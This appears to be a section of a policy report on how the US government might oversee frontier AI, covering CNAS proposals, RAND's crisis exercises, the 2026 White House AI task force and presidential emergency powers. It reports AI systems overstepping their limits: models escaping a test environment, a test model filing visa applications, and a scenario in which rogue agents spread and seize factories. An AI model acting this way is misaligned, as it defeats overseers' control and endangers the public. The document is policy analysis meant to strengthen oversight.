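The board is probably the hardest part to achieve. Congress would have to give it binding authority, and a President who had started the project to beat China would have good reason to resist experts who could stop the project. Without the board, the President and his appointees would decide whether to continue. A government project would end the race between American companies, but its leaders would still feel pressure from the race with China, and no independent American lab would be left to take a more cautious approach.

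### Preparing without taking over

Egan and colleagues, writing for CNAS with funding from the philanthropic group Founders Pledge, would leave development to the companies. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government is responsible for national security but the companies have most of the technical knowledge. Most of their nine recommendations are meant to prepare the executive branch to act.

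The first is to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, the lead agency on AI risks. They want it to have $59.2 million a year, which would cover 100 staff, $5 million of computing power, and $20 million for contracts, grants and travel. CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025, while its British counterpart was due to get $88 million for 2026. The proposed budget is about 0.05% of what American investors put into private AI in 2024. Even with that budget, CAISI would struggle to hire. The best-paid evaluation job in its parent agency's 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering up to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

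Second, they want better information from the companies. They would have Congress protect whistleblowers who report AI dangers, and have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy plan for mandatory reporting and testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. The Defense Production Act has let the President demand information from industry, and the government used it for 17 industrial assessments between 2018 and 2024. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act's main powers lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed them by November 1.

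The next four recommendations are meant to help the government change policy faster. A working group led by the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council would bring the agencies together. It would write playbooks listing the legal powers available for different AI dangers, because an ordinary federal regulation can take two to three years. It would also report to Congress, quarterly at first, so that lawmakers knew which powers the government lacked. American officials would coordinate policy with allies, since chip controls depend on countries such as Japan and the Netherlands.

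The last three proposals concern accidents and attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would update its response plans with help from AI companies. The companies would also join a center for sharing information about threats and take part in regular exercises. A new AI Security Review Board would investigate serious incidents. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. That board had part-time members and could not demand documents, so Egan and colleagues want the new one to have full-time members and subpoena power. Finally, American officials would discuss incident response with other countries, including China.

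The executive could form the working group, write the playbooks and run the exercises within months, without waiting for Congress. But Congress would have to appropriate CAISI's budget, and the review board would almost certainly need a new law to get subpoena power. The plan is also vague about when voluntary cooperation would count as having failed. If the government waited for clear evidence of failure, it might get that evidence only after a company had hidden something important.

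By June 2026 the debate had moved on to what Congress should do. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had also drafted a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act. Companies have knowledge that is useful for writing the rules, but Congress will need independent advice to notice what their proposals leave out. A properly funded CAISI could provide some of that advice.

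### Whether the middle option can last

Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to keep developing AI under light rules, but they also expect rival states to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them. These positions may be hard to reconcile. They write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway, financed by powerful corporations. A Chinese official looking at a huge American datacenter would have little reason to care who owned it, because Washington could take over a superintelligence that a private company built there. Much of the tree of outcomes would therefore apply to a company's project too.

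If so, MAIM probably requires Washington to be able to stop its own companies, though this is an inference and is not stated in the paper. If Beijing threatened to attack an American lab that was about to start an intelligence recursion, and the President decided to back down, he would have to make the company back down too. The proposed tests would not give him that power, because they mainly check whether outsiders could misuse a model, and a recursion could happen inside a lab before the company released anything. Liability would come too late to stop the recursion.

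The president's emergency powers might not be enough to stop a company's AI research. Presidents have relied most often on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but it covers only threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. The cybersecurity agency's emergency directives bind only federal agencies and the systems contractors run for them, so they would not apply to a company's own research. The Defense Production Act comes closest to authorizing an order to stop, but a company would very likely challenge that order in court.

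In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They said their companies were close to fully automating this research. IFP recommends that the government use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. A US promise to China about the pace of research would mean little if the government could not enforce it on American companies.

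Sabotage may partly deter companies directly, as a defender of the middle option could argue, because investors won't fund a training run that they expect a foreign government to ruin. But a company has no intelligence service to tell it where Beijing's limits are, and it may expect the American military to protect it.

A more convincing reply is that the government can have the power to stop one activity without nationalizing the industry. Congress could require companies to report plans for fully automated AI research and authorize the President to halt it, while leaving the rest of their work alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe some of the technology this would need, such as chips that require authorization to train models or join larger networks. They also mention "joint off-switches" that would let several states disable a project together. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommends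 tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, which could help officials decide when to act.

With that addition, the middle option looks stable enough to defend, but it is no longer as light. If companies need the President's permission to start a recursion, he is in effect licensing it, and the government would need the expertise that Hendrycks and his co-authors say most agencies lack. Beijing would also have to believe that he would refuse permission to a company about to put the United States far ahead.

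Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies on resilience, so it depends less on convincing Beijing of this. But resilience against China would not protect Americans from a recursion that their own companies failed to control, so a President who preferred Rideout would still have good reason to want the power to stop one.

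## How a President would decide in a crisis, and what checks would apply

Congress may not give a President the power to stop an intelligence recursion until something has already gone wrong. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are based on a broader expectation that AGI policy will probably develop through crises that force officials to respond. In *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), a report on one set of these exercises, Gregory Smith and three RAND colleagues argue that AGI's effects are too large and too uncertain for the government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. The government can still prepare by working out beforehand what officials would need to know and be able to do in a crisis.

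The exercises start from this premise, so they can't test it, but events in 2026 fit it fairly well. The White House announced its AI task force in October, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

### The Day After AGI exercises

Each exercise takes two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 participants. In the Robot Insurgency runs, participants played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that recommends courses of action to the President. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the group on a crisis set in the near future, and the participants discussed options from their fictional staffs and recommended a response. In a second turn, the crisis changed, usually for the worse, and they had to advise the President again. RAND analysts then reviewed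 the notes to identify the judgments the advice had depended on and the capabilities and plans participants had wanted.

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. It begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

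Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and started taking over factories for no known reason.

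Participants gave incompatible advice depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A President who wrongly blamed China and mobilized against it would therefore make the cooperation he needed much harder to get.

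Participants suggested steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacenters that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The government would need help from companies even to understand the attack. Participants noted that most AI talent is in the private sector, and that the owners of the affected networks would have much of the information about what the AI was doing. Some wanted the government to build its own team to analyze AI models quickly, while others preferred a standing arrangement with the labs. Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues, reports a similar problem, with participants having to judge whether the company's technical claims were true.

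They also lacked plans. In every run of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to shut down the infected or most vulnerable machines but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how best to disconnect them, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks needed to coordinate a response. Ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single datacenter to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

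All four groups wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI to be in place before any crisis began. The channel for AI talks that Trump and Xi ordered in May 2026 could serve this purpose.

### Belief in a first-mover advantage

In Two Moonshots, participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead. Participants who expected a lasting lead recommended a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues say would have required "short-circuiting" the government's traditional processes. This belief also affected how seriously participants took options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

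Participants often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give labs sensitive or even classified data. These measures suggest which processes might be at risk. Ordinarily, Congress has to appropriate the money, agencies usually take public comments before they relax a regulation, and officials vet people before showing them secrets. The first two processes also let people outside the White House object.

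If a lead would last and China might be months away from it, following a year-long procedure could mean losing. But nobody in the room could check whether a lead would last, and the argument depends on that. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage. Hendrycks's group, Fearon and Stokes disagree about this even without the pressure of a crisis, so a quick official assessment would probably involve a lot of guesswork.

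The company in the scenario also has an interest in convincing the President that it has built AGI and that the lead will last, because it is more likely to get federal support if the President believes both. An aggressive response would bypass procedures that offer some of the best opportunities to test those claims.

The exercises can't show how often real officials would reason this way. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one current or former government staff member, while another was all current and former officials. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Nobody played the President, so the results are about the advice he might get and can't predict what he would do with it.

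RAND hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, which partly explains the demand for better attribution. The sharp change in advice depending on the suspected attacker is more informative. The exercises also help find gaps. If experienced officials ask for a shutdown plan and can't name one, the government should find out whether it has one, though some plans may be classified.

### What the White House has set up

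On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

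The name follows an executive order of September 29 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

The new term makes the analysts' distinctions harder to use. If every AI system is called a super intelligence, officials can't use the term to mark a threshold for action, and the government needs another word for AI vastly better than people. The order also can't change how existing statutes define AI, because only Congress can amend them.

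On the day of the order, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. The companies committed to internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which leaves unclear what would happen to a company that broke it.

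The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

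*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

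The reporting system is close to what RAND's participants and Egan and colleagues wanted, because officials could learn of an incident through it before they read about it in the press. But without a law requiring reports, a company could still keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. A warning to the companies is a weak substitute for the mandatory reporting that Egan and colleagues wanted the White House to plan for.

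The Force also resembles the working group that Egan and colleagues proposed, though theirs would have reported to Congress regularly. They wanted CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to lead on AI risks, but none of the Force's four leaders comes from Commerce. The study of AI risk could be a first step toward the response plans that RAND's participants lacked, but someone would still have to write and rehearse them.

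Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to identify an attacker, so he is well placed to get an answer quickly. But directors of national intelligence normally give assessments to the Principals Committee and leave policy advice to others. If Clayton gave both in a crisis, he might find it harder to admit that the evidence for his preferred response was weak.

Nguyen expects the Force to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, like the one that sets rules for American stockbrokers, which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves, and suggests that a national laboratory or similar center help decide what to measure. He also wants agreed procedures for notifying the government of major incidents. This would help fill the gap in planning but would still leave the government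 dependent on the companies' expertise.

Two other presidential documents from 2026 address parts of the analysts' agenda. A June memorandum told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems they field are "steerable" and "controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also directed agencies to protect frontier models and datacenters from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Protecting datacenters is closer to the Rideout strategy than to MAIM, which relies on datacenters staying vulnerable.

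The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed Kupor's office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. If the government can compete with the labs' salaries, new recruits could reduce its dependence on company experts.

### What the main texts say about concentrated power

A government strong enough to control superintelligence could also use it against its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might allow a state with a strategic monopoly to become an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They consider how the monopoly would affect government at home as well as the state's power abroad, so the warning applies to the United States as well as China.

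The paper proposes spreading power through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on public questions, and by giving individuals shares of computing power. An assembly might make decisions about AI more legitimate, but a President could ignore it unless the law gave it authority. A share of computing power would give people a stake in the AI economy, but the chips would still be in datacenters that the government might commandeer. Both proposals would therefore need support from the legislature and courts, but the paper has no chapter on either branch.

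RAND's exercises also concentrate on the executive. Participants played cabinet members advising the President, and nobody represented Congress or the courts. Two groups did discuss civil rights when they considered building shutdown switches into networked machines. Egan and colleagues and Hastings-Woodhouse both give Congress a much larger role. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed safety board could stop a President from restarting a government AGI project.

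### Covert action, force and emergency powers

A President who wanted to sabotage a Chinese training run in secret would face few legal obstacles. His written approval must state that the operation supports an identifiable foreign-policy objective and is important to national security, and it can't authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. Normally he must notify the intelligence committees before the operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he may limit this notice to eight senior members of Congress. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain the delay. The committees can't veto the operation, but they can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund it further.

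Cyber Command might face even fewer checks. A 2018 law treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the covert-action rules. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, so China might learn of an attack on one of its datacenters before Congress does.

Congress has the power to declare war, but Presidents of both parties have ordered limited military strikes without its approval, as Trump did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Justice Department has long argued that such strikes are lawful if they serve important national interests and are limited enough in nature, scope and duration not to amount to a war. An open strike on China would be much harder to defend on those terms, because China might well retaliate.

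Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. These deadlines may restrain a long war, but missiles could destroy a datacenter in minutes. Judges have usually avoided ruling on whether military operations are lawful.

The law is less clear about the domestic shutdowns that RAND's participants wanted. The Communications Act of 1934, as amended during the Second World War, lets the President close or take control of wire communications during a war or threat of war. No court has decided whether this power covers the internet, and an attack by a rogue AI with no state behind it might not count as a threat of war. Companies could challenge a shutdown order in court, but a judge might hesitate to block it while people were dying.

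### The President as sole guardian

In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026), Steven Cash objects to treating the President as the only guardian AI needs. Cash is a former CIA lawyer and intelligence officer, and he runs the advocacy group of former national-security officials that published the paper in November. He quotes Trump's statement of September 14 that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He thinks Trump's vocabulary supports this claim to power. In his view, people can govern an artificial thing they have made, but calling it "superior" places it above them and lets Trump present himself as the one person fit to deal with it on their behalf.

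The argument about vocabulary is the weaker part, especially since the official term is "super", not "superior". But the statement of September 14 plainly leaves out Congress and the courts. Trump has since involved other people through the accord, which relies on the companies, and the Force, which draws on several agencies. However, the Force reports to him and the accord is voluntary, so neither gives Congress or a judge any new power to restrain him.

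There is still a good case for letting a President act first. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a single executive can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and AI could make those qualities more valuable. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents spread around the world in about a week. If a recursion made AI progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks's group supposes, ten months of ordinary progress would happen during a month of debate. An open debate could also reveal the methods the government meant to use. And voters can hold one President responsible more easily than 535 members of Congress.

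This case is strongest for defensive steps the government can reverse, such as isolating a compromised datacenter. The President could take them before anyone knew who was responsible, and Congress could review them afterward. It is much weaker for a strike on China, which he could not undo if the intelligence proved wrong.

Some AI crises would also leave time for Congress to act. The Chinese program in Two Moonshots was meant to take a year. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized force against those responsible within three days. Presidents relied on that authorization for more than two decades, even against groups that did not exist in 2001. If Congress gives the President emergency powers over AI, it would be wise to define them narrowly and set an expiration date.

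Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will chair the committees that receive covert-action notices and can subpoena officials and AI companies. The Force's 120 days end in February, so Democrats could call Clayton to explain its conclusions while there is still time to change them. Passing a law that Trump opposes would be harder, because overriding his veto takes two thirds of each house. The budget may be their best leverage, since the Force's agencies will need money from Congress for any new work on AI.
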